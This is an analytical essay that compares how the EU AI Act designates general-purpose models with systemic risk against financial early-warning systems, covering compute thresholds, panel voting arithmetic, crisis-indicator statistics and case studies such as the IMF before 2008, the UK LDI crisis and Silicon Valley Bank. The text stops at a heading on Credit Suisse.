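Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk, the stricter class, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

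A common rule of thumb for language models gives a rough figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below it.

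Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model stays in the stricter class.

The provider has a heavy burden of proof because, under Article 52, it must show that its model presents no systemic risk. The provider of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may be able to show quite easily that the model is well behind the best ones of 2026. That would not be enough, because a weaker model can still help someone write malicious software.

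The compute figure is in one respect harder to manipulate than the bank score, since it is cumulative and a company can't lower it temporarily at year-end. However, outsiders can check a bank's score, because the Basel Committee publishes the sample totals and large banks have to disclose their 13 indicators. With AI, usually only the provider knows how much computation it used, and it may have some discretion over what to count. The Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run, and a company close to the threshold has a reason to interpret those terms narrowly.

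### What training compute measures badly in 2026

The threshold is absolute, whereas the bank score is relative, so it has the opposite problem. Ordinary growth does not push more and more banks over 130, because their scores depend on their shares of the same total. But as companies train larger models, more models pass 10^25 every year, including some far behind the frontier. The presumption then fits the Act's definition less and less well. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and is expected under the Act to take account of better algorithms and hardware.

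Raising the threshold would exclude unremarkable models now above it, but it would also make it easier to miss capable models below it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and half that in 2027, so a later model could match one that nobody doubted was systemic and still escape the presumption.

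Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. If the same company made both, the regulator can at least ask how much computation it took to produce the answers. If the developer collected the answers from a competitor's service, that computation may not appear in anyone's notification.

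Training compute also leaves out what happens after release. Current models often do better on hard problems when given more time to reason, and agents can use search engines, run code and divide a task among several copies. Two customers can therefore get very different results from the same model, depending on their budget and tools. The threshold also doesn't track progress among the strongest models. The models tested before and after the jump in the British cyberattack test were presumably all well above 10^25, so the Act would treat them alike.

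The number is still useful. A provider can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and large training runs still produce most of the strongest models. It works reasonably well for deciding which providers to look at first, but badly for ruling out the rest.

### How an alert can catch what the number misses

The Act's authors foresaw some of this. Article 51 has a second route into the stricter class, by a decision of the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission judges this by seven criteria in Annex XIII:

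- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
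- the number of registered end users

The annex gives no weights or passing score. The Commission therefore has a clear cutoff for large models and, for other models, a list of factors much like the one FSOC applies to companies.

Suppose the developer of the model with 6.3 × 10^24 operations distilled it from a much stronger one. The presumption does not apply, but panel members can test the model with ordinary tools, without knowing how much computation its training took. They find that it breaks into simulated company networks about as often as the leading models do. If 31 of them vote for an alert, they can submit the test results under the evaluation criterion, and the AI Office has to decide whether to act.

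The reach criteria could also cover a model that is no longer at the frontier but that thousands of businesses have built into their products, because Article 51 accepts an equivalent impact in place of frontier capabilities. A flaw in such a model could affect all those businesses at once, which is fairly close to what bank supervisors mean by systemic.

A provider could contest a designation by pointing to an awkward cross-reference in Article 52. If a model falls below the numerical threshold but still seems to qualify, the panel would naturally send an alert that it meets the conditions of Article 51. But Article 52, in describing how the Commission designates a model after an alert, refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. The slip probably does little harm, because Article 51 mentions alerts without distinguishing between the two grounds and the Commission can also designate a model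 on its own initiative. A careful panel would still cite both grounds where the evidence allows.

After designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with new, objective and detailed reasons. Six months is short compared with BNP Paribas's two-year wait for its surcharge, but it may still be too long for a model that people can download and run themselves, because a later restriction does not remove the copies they already have.

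A score like the one for banks could replace both the number and the list of factors, but its division by the sample total would be hard to apply to models. A bank with 3% of the world's payments would disrupt roughly 3% of them if it failed, and it matters less if others can easily take over. If ten models can all help someone design a pathogen, each does not become a tenth as dangerous as it would be alone. Restricting only one would achieve little, which is a reason to deal with all ten. A score for models would have to measure what each can do against a standard that doesn't depend on the other models, and somebody would have to keep revising that standard.

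Even then, some models would fall outside the panel's remit. A specialised program that designs proteins may need far fewer than 10^25 operations and still be more useful to a bioweapons maker than any chatbot. If it can't perform a wide range of other tasks, it is not a general-purpose model, so the panel cannot send an alert about it on either ground.

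## Choosing between false alarms and missed dangers

Somebody has to decide how high to set the cut-off for a bank score or the majority required in a vote. A low threshold will lead a trigger body to warn of many dangers that never arrive, while a high one will lead it to miss some that do. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but with any given evidence, reducing one increases the other. Economists who try to predict financial crises have found a fairly simple way to quantify this trade-off.

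### Counting the two errors

Suppose economists have an indicator that gives a signal in some years and not in others. They check it against 20 years of data from each of 50 countries, or 1,000 years in total. Crises followed 40 of those years.

| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| No signal | 8 | 816 | 824 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

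The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis years with a signal, here 32 ÷ 40 = 80%, so the indicator missed 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of calm years with a signal, 144 ÷ 960 = 15%. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, 0.15 ÷ 0.80 = 0.19. A lower ratio is better, and a random signal would have a ratio of about 1.

Researchers often ranked indicators by this ratio, but it can favour a nearly useless one. An indicator that gives a signal in only 10% of pre-crisis years and 1% of calm years has a ratio of 0.1, which looks better than 0.19 although the indicator misses nine crises out of ten. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (Detken, Weeken and colleagues, 2014) describes a partial remedy by Claudio Borio and Mathias Drehmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). They looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds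 that catch at least two-thirds of crises.

### How much a policymaker fears each error

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, brought the policymaker's own preferences into the calculation. They defined a loss:

L = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm periods wrongly flagged)

The weight θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for someone who fears missing a crisis more than raising a false alarm.

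A policymaker can also ignore the indicator. Never raising the alarm means missing every crisis, for a loss of θ. Keeping the alarm on all the time means flagging every calm period, for a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator is only worth having if it beats the better of these two habits, so its usefulness is

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − L

For the indicator with 20% missed and 15% false alarms, this gives:

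| θ | Loss without the indicator | Loss with it | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 (never raise the alarm) | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 (either habit) | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 (permanent alarm) | 0.190 | 0.010 |

The indicator is equally accurate in every row. At θ = 0.5 it removes almost two-thirds of the loss, but for someone who greatly fears missing a danger, it is barely better than a permanent alarm.

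Such a person could lower the threshold to catch more crises, but this helps less than one might hope. Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on 18 industrial countries. They were trying to predict costly asset-price booms rather than banking crises. These were booms in property and share prices after which growth fell at least three percentage points short of potential over three years. For each θ they chose the best threshold, with these results for the winning indicators:

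| θ | Best indicator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global money supply, relative to trend | 38% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Global private credit, relative to trend | 82% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Real GDP, relative to trend | 99% | 63% | 0.07 |

At θ = 0.8 the best they could do was an alarm that sounded in almost two-thirds of calm periods.

Alessi and Detken thought central bankers probably had a θ below 0.5 before the crisis. The public blames officials who end a boom because of a false alarm, and officials who were right can't show what would have happened if they had done nothing. In Detken and colleagues' paper, a group of central bank and supervisory experts advising the ESRB assumed that θ had since risen to at least 0.5.

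Many people would choose a θ well above 0.8 for a model that might help somebody kill thousands of people. They should then probably expect less from a panel that singles out particular models and put more effort into safeguards that apply to every advanced model all the time, which are the equivalent of the permanent alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

The first table also shows that only 32 of the 176 signals (about 18%) came before a crisis. The share is low because calm years outnumber pre-crisis years by 24 to 1, so even an indicator that is wrong in only a small share of calm years gives many false alarms.

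The base rate, which is the probability of a crisis before anyone looks at the indicator, is 4% a year in this case. A signal raises the probability to 18%, and no signal lowers it to about 1%. An 18% chance of a banking crisis is a very serious risk, though a finance minister who hears that four out of five alarms are wrong may be tempted to ignore the next one.

The loss formula obscures this imbalance because it uses the share of each type of year misclassified, not the number. At θ = 0.5, missing one of the 40 pre-crisis years counts as much as wrongly flagging 24 calm ones, so these "balanced" preferences already penalize a miss far more than a false alarm. Sarlin's *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* proposed a version that includes the base rate, so that the weight applies to individual mistakes. Alessi and Detken's *On policymakers' loss functions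 and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2014) replied that the results then depend too much on tiny changes in the weight.

The example supports them. With a 4% base rate, a weight of 0.96 in Sarlin's version corresponds to θ = 0.5, and a weight of 0.99 to a θ slightly above 0.8. A change of 0.03 in the weight takes the same indicator from very useful to almost worthless, and no committee knows its preferences that precisely. Still, Sarlin has a point that officials should know how many false alarms they are accepting for each crisis caught. They could keep the simpler formula and calculate that number separately.

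### Testing the credit-to-GDP gap

The best-known indicator in this field is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, economists add up all lending to households and non-financial companies, divide the total by yearly GDP and subtract the long-term trend of that ratio. If credit is 170% of GDP and the trend is 160%, the gap is 10 percentage points. A large gap means borrowing has grown unusually fast compared with the income available to repay it. The Basel Committee made the gap the starting point for deciding when banks should build countercyclical buffers.

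Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared the credit-to-GDP gap with many alternatives around more than 40 crises in 36 countries. The gap performed best, and it typically started rising three or four years before a crisis, early enough for banks to raise capital. With the alarm set at 10 points, it caught 67% of crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16, which implies false alarms in about 11% of calm periods. But every indicator they tried gave some false signals, so they concluded officials would also have to use judgement.

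These economists already knew which crises they were looking for. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (Borio and Drehmann, 2009) applied a harder test, checking whether indicators from the pair's earlier work would have given warning of the crisis then under way. The indicators were fairly successful for several banking systems, including the American one. Cross-border lending made crises harder to predict, because a bank can lose heavily on a credit boom abroad while credit at home looks normal.

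The best indicator also depends on how far away a crisis is. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), Drehmann and Mikael Juselius found that the credit gap was the best indicator at long horizons. Closer to a crisis, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, did better.

Detken and colleagues describe the most thorough European test, run by the ESRB's expert group. The group listed 33 crises in EU countries between 1970 and 2012, of which 25 had enough data. A signal counted as correct if it came between five years and one year before a crisis. The best threshold for θ = 0.5 was a gap of 2.7 points, which gave a hit rate of 86%, a false-alarm rate of 39% and a usefulness of 0.24. This threshold caught more crises than the BIS economists' 10-point threshold and gave far more false alarms, though the two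 studies used different data.

The group also calculated a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The gap was larger in a random quarter from the run-up to a crisis than in a random calm quarter 79% of the time. That figure would be 50% for a useless indicator and 100% for a perfect one.

The gap's performance varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. It did well in 11 of the 16 countries where the group could test it. In Germany and the Netherlands it gave a signal in fewer than half of the pre-crisis quarters. In Ireland it gave a signal in every pre-crisis quarter, but also in 68% of the calm quarters, because the Irish gap stayed positive for more than 20 years.

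Fourteen of the 33 crises were part of the global crisis of 2008, so the sample contains fewer than 33 separate events. The list also includes "would-be" crises, which members thought policy or some outside event had prevented. Without them, a warning that led a government to prevent a crisis would count as a false alarm. But deciding what would have happened takes judgement, and counting would-be crises too generously can make an indicator look better than it is.

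### What later critics found

Much of the criticism concerns the trend. The Basel Committee calculates it with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a statistical method that draws a smooth line through past data. The econometrician James Hamilton argued in 2018 that nobody should use this filter, because it creates patterns that are not in the data and behaves differently at the end of a series, which is where policymakers always have to use it. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the recent part of the trend. Officials could therefore see a worrying gap and learn years later that there had been none.

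Other researchers have tried to improve or replace the gap. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, use almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and conclude that the trend should follow recent data much more closely than the Basel Committee's does. *Measuring the Credit Gap* argues that simple growth in credit relative to GDP over five years predicts crises more reliably than the gap does. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, points out that the gap is not always the best guide to how much capital banks will need for unusually large loan losses. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) of the BIS, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept many of the criticisms but think some critics have misunderstood what the buffer and the indicator are for.

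Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, compared the main methods on data from 41 economies from 1970 to 2017. A version of Hamilton's alternative did slightly better than the Basel gap, with one more correct quarter over ten years, but only when they estimated it for all countries together. With any of the methods, about 30% of signals were wrong, so a policymaker who followed them mechanically would be wrong for about three years in ten.

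That result makes the dispute over the filter seem fairly minor. Combining the gap with other indicators, such as house prices and debt service, probably helps more, and Detken and colleagues found that it reduced false alarms. Indicators of possible triggers may also help, because the credit gap shows that an economy is vulnerable but not what might set off a crisis. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes SPOT, an attempt by researchers at the European Central Bank to use AI to estimate from millions of news reports how likely and how severe possible trigger events are.

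The thresholds are less reliable than they look. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) warn that a threshold chosen to fit past crises tends to shift as new data arrive and to perform worse on new cases than on old ones. Detken and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold should start a discussion about the buffer, and a figure like 2.7 seems too uncertain to justify much more than that.

### A vote is also a threshold

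The EU's scientific panel has no indicator with a cut-off, but it needs 31 votes out of 60 for an alert, and that number does the same job. Suppose each member would vote for an alert 60% of the time when a model is dangerous and 27.5% of the time when it is harmless. These are mediocre judges. If all 60 vote and judge independently, the chance of an alert is

sum, for k from 31 to 60, of C(60, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(60 − k)

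where p is the chance that one member votes yes and C(60, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of 60.

| Rule | Alert if the model is dangerous | Alert if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 60% | 27.5% |
| 31 of 60, independent | 93% | 0.006% |
| 20 of 60, independent | Almost 100% | 19% |
| 31 of 60, all relying on one test | 80% | 15% |

When its members judge independently, the panel does far better than any one of them, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. With the threshold lowered to 20 votes, the panel would catch the remaining dangerous models but would also raise false alarms about almost one in five harmless models.

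If members become more cautious and each votes yes only 40% of the time when the danger is real, the chance of an alert falls from 93% to 4%. Low turnout also makes an alert less likely. If 45 members vote and each still has a 60% chance of voting yes, they reach the 31 votes needed for an alert only 14% of the time.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that members make their errors independently. The last row of the table instead assumes that all 60 members rely on the same laboratory test, which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. Each member has a 70% chance of voting yes if the test shows a danger and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A single member is then exactly as accurate as before, voting yes on 60% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 27.5% of harmless ones (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.2). But the panel almost always votes in line with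 the test, so it is no more accurate than the test alone, and a wrong result misleads all the members at once.

Shared opinions can do even more harm. If 20 members thought warnings about AI were overblown and voted no on every alert, while the other 40 judged independently, the panel would need 31 of those 40 votes to send an alert. Its chance of sending one about a dangerous model would drop from 93% to under 2%. If the 20 always voted yes instead, the panel would send an alert about a harmless model more than half the time.

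Real experts fall somewhere between judging independently and voting as a bloc, and nobody has measured where. A panel can at least have its members study different evidence or run separate tests, and write down their views before discussing them. The AI Office could then learn much more from a vote of 50 to 10 than from the same result among people who had all read one company's report.

### No base rate for AI catastrophes

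Economists can debate the credit gap because they can test it against past financial crises. There is no similar record for AI because no AI catastrophe, such as a model helping terrorists start a pandemic, has happened. The incidents of summer 2026 were much smaller, and it is unclear how many of them would make a catastrophe likely.

Five years of using powerful AI agents without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the true risk were 45% a year, the chance of five quiet years in a row would be 0.55^5, or about 5%. At the usual statistical standard, the record would therefore only just exclude a risk of 45% a year. It would also cover only past models, while the panel has to judge new ones.

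The panel can't interpret a test result without knowing the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous. The next table varies only that share. The test still misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 4% | 18% |
| 20% | 57% |

Two competent experts could look at the same test result and, because they started from different assumptions, one could report a 0.5% chance of danger and the other 57%. No one knows the test's true hit rate either, and measuring it would require models already known to be dangerous.

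### Cheap responses, grades and forecasts

The panel doesn't have to settle the base rate before it does anything. A response is worth its cost if

probability of danger × harm prevented > cost of the response

Suppose a dangerous model would do €1 billion of damage. Sending the provider detailed questions costs €200,000 in total staff time and gives the AI Office a 50% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.04%. Withdrawing the model prevents all the harm but costs €300 million, so the probability must exceed 30%. An expert who puts the probability at 0.5% and one who puts it at 57% would disagree about withdrawal, but both should support sending the questions. These figures are invented, but the difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive responses is probably very large in practice too.

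This is a good argument for graded alerts, much like Denmark's ladder of observations, warnings and recommendations. The panel could use bands like these:

| Grade | Estimated chance of serious harm within a year | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.1–1% | Questions to the provider |
| Concern | 1–10% | Evaluation of the model |
| Urgent | Above 10% | Immediate evaluation, with restrictions ready if it confirms the danger |

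The AI Act has no such grades, but the panel may include in an alert whatever it considers relevant, which could be a grade. Each alert would still need 31 votes, so the panel would have to send a concern with less support to the AI Office as ordinary advice. However, members may settle on the middle grade to avoid an argument, and the AI Office may learn to ignore the lowest.

Keeping the lower grades confidential might help. Detken and colleagues cite the argument that policymakers can tolerate more false alarms from a model whose predictions they don't publish. The reasoning is that a signal leads only to an internal review, and nobody loses credibility if no crisis follows. The same should hold for an AI alert that leads only to a few questions, although secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if the panel is often wrong.

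A yes-or-no vote also mixes up members' estimates of the danger with their willingness to accept it. Two members may both put the chance of serious harm at 10% and still vote differently because one fears false alarms more. If members recorded their probabilities before voting, the AI Office could see whether they disagreed about the danger or about how much danger to accept. It could also distinguish a panel in which everyone says 20% from one in which half say 39% and half say 1%, though both average 20%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz suggest setting the probability threshold in advance, from preferences alone, and the panel could likewise agree beforehand on the probability at which it would send an alert.

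Recorded forecasts also let the panel learn, provided they concern events that happen often enough to check. Members could estimate the chance that another model will break out of a test and enter a company's systems within six months, or that a new model will pass a given hacking test by spring. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. After a few dozen forecasts, the panel would know whether events its members call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time.

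A good record of forecasting break-outs and hacking-test results would be better evidence than a confident manner that someone can judge the risk of a catastrophe, but it would not be proof. The most important forecasts are also the hardest to score. If members put the chance of serious harm at 30% unless the AI Office acts, and it does act, nobody will find out whether they were right. The ESRB's experts had the same problem with crises that governments might have averted, and could only use their judgement to add them to the list of crises.

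## What the financial bodies caught, missed and got wrong

A warning system can fail because nobody notices a danger (detection), because people notice it but think it too small or unlikely to matter (judgement), or because nobody with the power to act does enough about it (follow-up). The cases below, from 2002 to 2023, are the well-documented ones. Most are disasters, so they are good evidence of how these bodies fail but not of how often they do.

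### The IMF's optimism before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) can't order rich countries to do anything, but one of its main jobs is to warn its members about risks. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of IMF management, reviewed how well it did that job from 2004 to 2007 in an unusually frank report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The report found that staff mostly had not identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis and told member countries about them. It did not blame staff for failing to predict the crisis's date or size.

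In April 2007, when American subprime lenders were already collapsing, the IMF forecast that world growth would "continue to be strong" and judged that risks had fallen since the previous September. It had praised light-touch regulation in the United States and recommended the American and British approach to other rich countries. IMF staff told Germany that its banks were not profitable enough and told Canada that its conservative banks earned less than American ones. They wanted these countries to relax rules, some of which later helped protect them.

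Iceland is the most embarrassing case. Its banking sector had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In 2007 IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable", and an internal task force cited the IMF's earlier work on Iceland as an example of how to analyse a financial system. One IMF board member objected that Iceland was working like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. After its 2007 review, the IMF left Iceland without a mission chief for about six months. The three largest Icelandic banks collapsed in October 2008.

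The IMF's twice-yearly report on financial stability had described many of the relevant risks, but only in general terms, without estimating their size, and its summary was reassuring. Officials in member countries complained of a "laundry list" of warnings with no priorities, and many admitted they read only the summaries. The evaluators did not think missing data was the main problem. In April 2008, IMF staff estimated that losses in the financial sector could reach $1 trillion, using data that had been available to them earlier. Senior officials in some rich countries called this alarmist.

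The IMF did much better with poorer countries. It had regularly assessed the vulnerability of emerging economies since 2001, and in September 2007 it gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every one that later asked for an IMF programme. This perfect hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since rating every country vulnerable would also achieve it. The exercise excluded rich countries, although some senior staff and board members had suggested including them in 2003–04. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments of their ratings.

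In 2009 IMF staff built a version of a crisis-risk model for rich countries, which nobody had tried to do before the crisis. When they ran it on data from 2006, it showed a high risk of a financial crisis in 2007 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. They designed it knowing what had happened, so this is weak evidence that it would have worked at the time.

### Those who did warn

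In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned central bankers about fund managers' incentives at their annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that managers gained much more from good returns than they lost from bad ones, so they had a reason to take risks that seldom materialise and that investors can't see (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). For example, a manager who guarantees someone else's debt collects a fee every year and seems to be doing well until the debtor defaults. Managers were also safest buying what their rivals bought, because those who lost money along with everyone else could easily find another job. Low interest rates, he said, made both problems worse.

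Rajan thought banks might not be able to calm a panic either, because they sold their simple loans but kept the most complicated part of the risk, and relied on being able to trade quickly to protect themselves. He concluded that there was a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Rajan was largely right, but he named no firm and gave no date or probability, and he admitted that nobody would know how serious these worries were until something tested the system. One of his few specific proposals was that fund managers should keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left. The IMF put the speech on its website and did not follow it up, although he repeated the argument elsewhere. To explain this, people most often told the evaluators that staff had thought the danger improbable, and some said that colleagues objected to Rajan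 taking the lead on financial matters.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had been making a related argument for longer. Borio and Lowe's *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002) presents evidence that financial instability is more likely when rapid credit growth coincides with large rises in asset prices. Borio and White's *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004) examines what this meant for central banks. They had presented the paper at Jackson Hole two years before Rajan's speech.

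Any assessment of the BIS's warnings before the financial crisis depends on which of its 2007 statements are counted. By June, weeks before the markets seized up, it was comparing the mood to that before the Great Depression, which "virtually nobody foresaw", according to a Telegraph report reposted in Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007). The conclusion of BIS's *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007) lists four concerns, beginning with inflation and ending with asset markets that were "priced to perfection". But the chapter on banks says that financial firms were "well placed to withstand the likely sources of strain over the near term".

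The IMF's record has the same problem. It warned insistently that investors could pull out of the dollar and set off a global recession, because the United States was borrowing so much from abroad. When the crisis came, investors fled into the dollar and interest rates fell to new lows. The IMF had raised a false alarm about one crisis and missed another, so it would be generous to credit it with expecting trouble of some kind.

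### Groupthink and self-censorship

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office attributed much of this to groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unexamined. Most IMF economists had similar training. They believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have financial crises. They also deferred to the big central banks, which had more data and many more economists. They had settled on the dollar as the main danger and paid little attention to evidence of other dangers.

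Staff also had good personal reasons to agree. Several senior people felt that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody suffered for being wrong along with everyone else. One staff member said of the IMF's largest shareholders, "You're owned by these governments". Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace someone on the team that assessed their country, but staff throughout the organisation knew that it happened.

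The evaluators heard of no overt pressure from the United States to soften the IMF's messages. They thought political constraints had played only a minor part, with the possible exception of self-censorship. Self-censorship would be harder to fix than overt pressure, because a rule against interference would not stop staff from censoring themselves.

Earlier reviews had already raised these problems, and the IMF had failed to follow them up. A 1995 review of its work on Mexico found that its culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and in 1999 outside reviewers wanted managers to back staff who gave frank advice. In their reply, IMF (2011), the IMF's staff pointed to several reforms, including a regular early-warning exercise and mandatory stability assessments for the most important financial centres.

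### British pension funds and the wrong stress test

The British case from 2022 is different because the right committee had looked at the right problem four years earlier.

Many British employers have promised their staff fixed pensions. Pension schemes like to hold long-term government bonds, called gilts, because their value moves with the cost of these promises. Schemes that can't afford enough gilts borrow to buy more, often through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Suppose an LDI fund holds £100 million of gilts and borrowed half the money to buy them. If interest rates rise and the gilts lose 30% of their value, the fund has £70 million of gilts and still owes £50 million, so its net assets have fallen from £50 million to £20 million. If it had borrowed £75 million, it would be insolvent. Either way, it must quickly sell gilts or get cash from the pension schemes.

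The pension schemes may even be better off after interest rates rise, because higher rates also reduce the present value of the pensions they owe. A supervisor who checked only whether the schemes could afford those pensions would have seen an improvement.

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) published its assessment of such borrowing in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2018). The Governor and the Chancellor had the subject on their agenda that December, according to the *Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2018). A member of the House of Lords later recalled, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Markets* (2022), that the Bank had found far more leverage and derivatives exposure in pension funds than in hedge funds.

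In a letter to Parliament, Jon Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said the committee had checked whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could meet demands for cash if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. The committee then called for closer monitoring, and the Bank worked with the Pensions Regulator on a survey of schemes in 2019.

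On 23 September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts, and the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. Fund managers told the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day. These sales would have pushed prices down further and forced more sales. The FPC recommended action, and on 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank had spent only £3.7 billion when Cunliffe wrote a week later.

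The committee detected the risk but, understandably, tested too small a shock. The largest previous daily rise in yields on record was 29 basis points, so a test of 100 must have looked cautious. The actual rise over four days was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. Past data were a poor guide because the funds' own forced sales helped drive yields up, and the more the funds borrowed, the larger the possible shock became. The committee had also tested the biggest users of derivatives, whereas the worst trouble was in pooled funds, which had to collect cash from many small and medium-sized schemes at once.

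Follow-up was the larger failure. The Pensions Regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), not the Bank, regulated pension schemes and LDI managers, and most of the funds were based abroad. A House of Lords committee found that regulators had been slow to recognise the danger even though the FPC had called for more information and a review of stress tests, according to UK Parliament's *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee*. Its members wanted the Bank to be able to order other regulators to act, according to Jones (2023), *Lawmakers call for Bank of England role in pensions after LDI debacle*. But the FPC had never used its existing power to make a formal recommendation about LDI to the FCA, which would have had to comply or explain why not.

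Once the danger was obvious, LDI funds raised tens of billions of pounds within weeks, according to Pensions Age's *Risk of LDI funds triggering 'fire sale' in gilt markets 'significantly reduced'*. In March 2023 the FPC recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of about 250 basis points.

The Bank has since found a similar weakness elsewhere in the gilt market. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reports that hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts and might have to sell in a downturn. This warning is still untested, but the Bank is considering limits on their borrowing.

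### Silicon Valley Bank, systemic from Sunday

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its published accounts showed that, by the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, a shortfall nearly as large as its entire equity.

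On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on Friday.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. On the Monday of the week it failed, Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, publicly warned that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses. He was right about the industry, but his warning did not identify the bank that would fail that Friday.

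On Sunday, March 12, 2023, officials declared that letting Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) depositors lose money would endanger the financial system, and they protected all the deposits. SVB had not been subject to the strictest rules because it was too small. In 2018, Congress had raised the asset threshold at which those rules applied automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) could not have designated SVB for stricter oversight, because it can designate only nonbank companies.

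The threshold classified banks as systemic by size. Silicon Valley Bank's failure mattered because customers of other banks could see that their own bank had similar bonds and similarly nervous depositors. Supervisors had enough information, but they misjudged the danger and followed up slowly.

### Credit Suisse, systemic from the start

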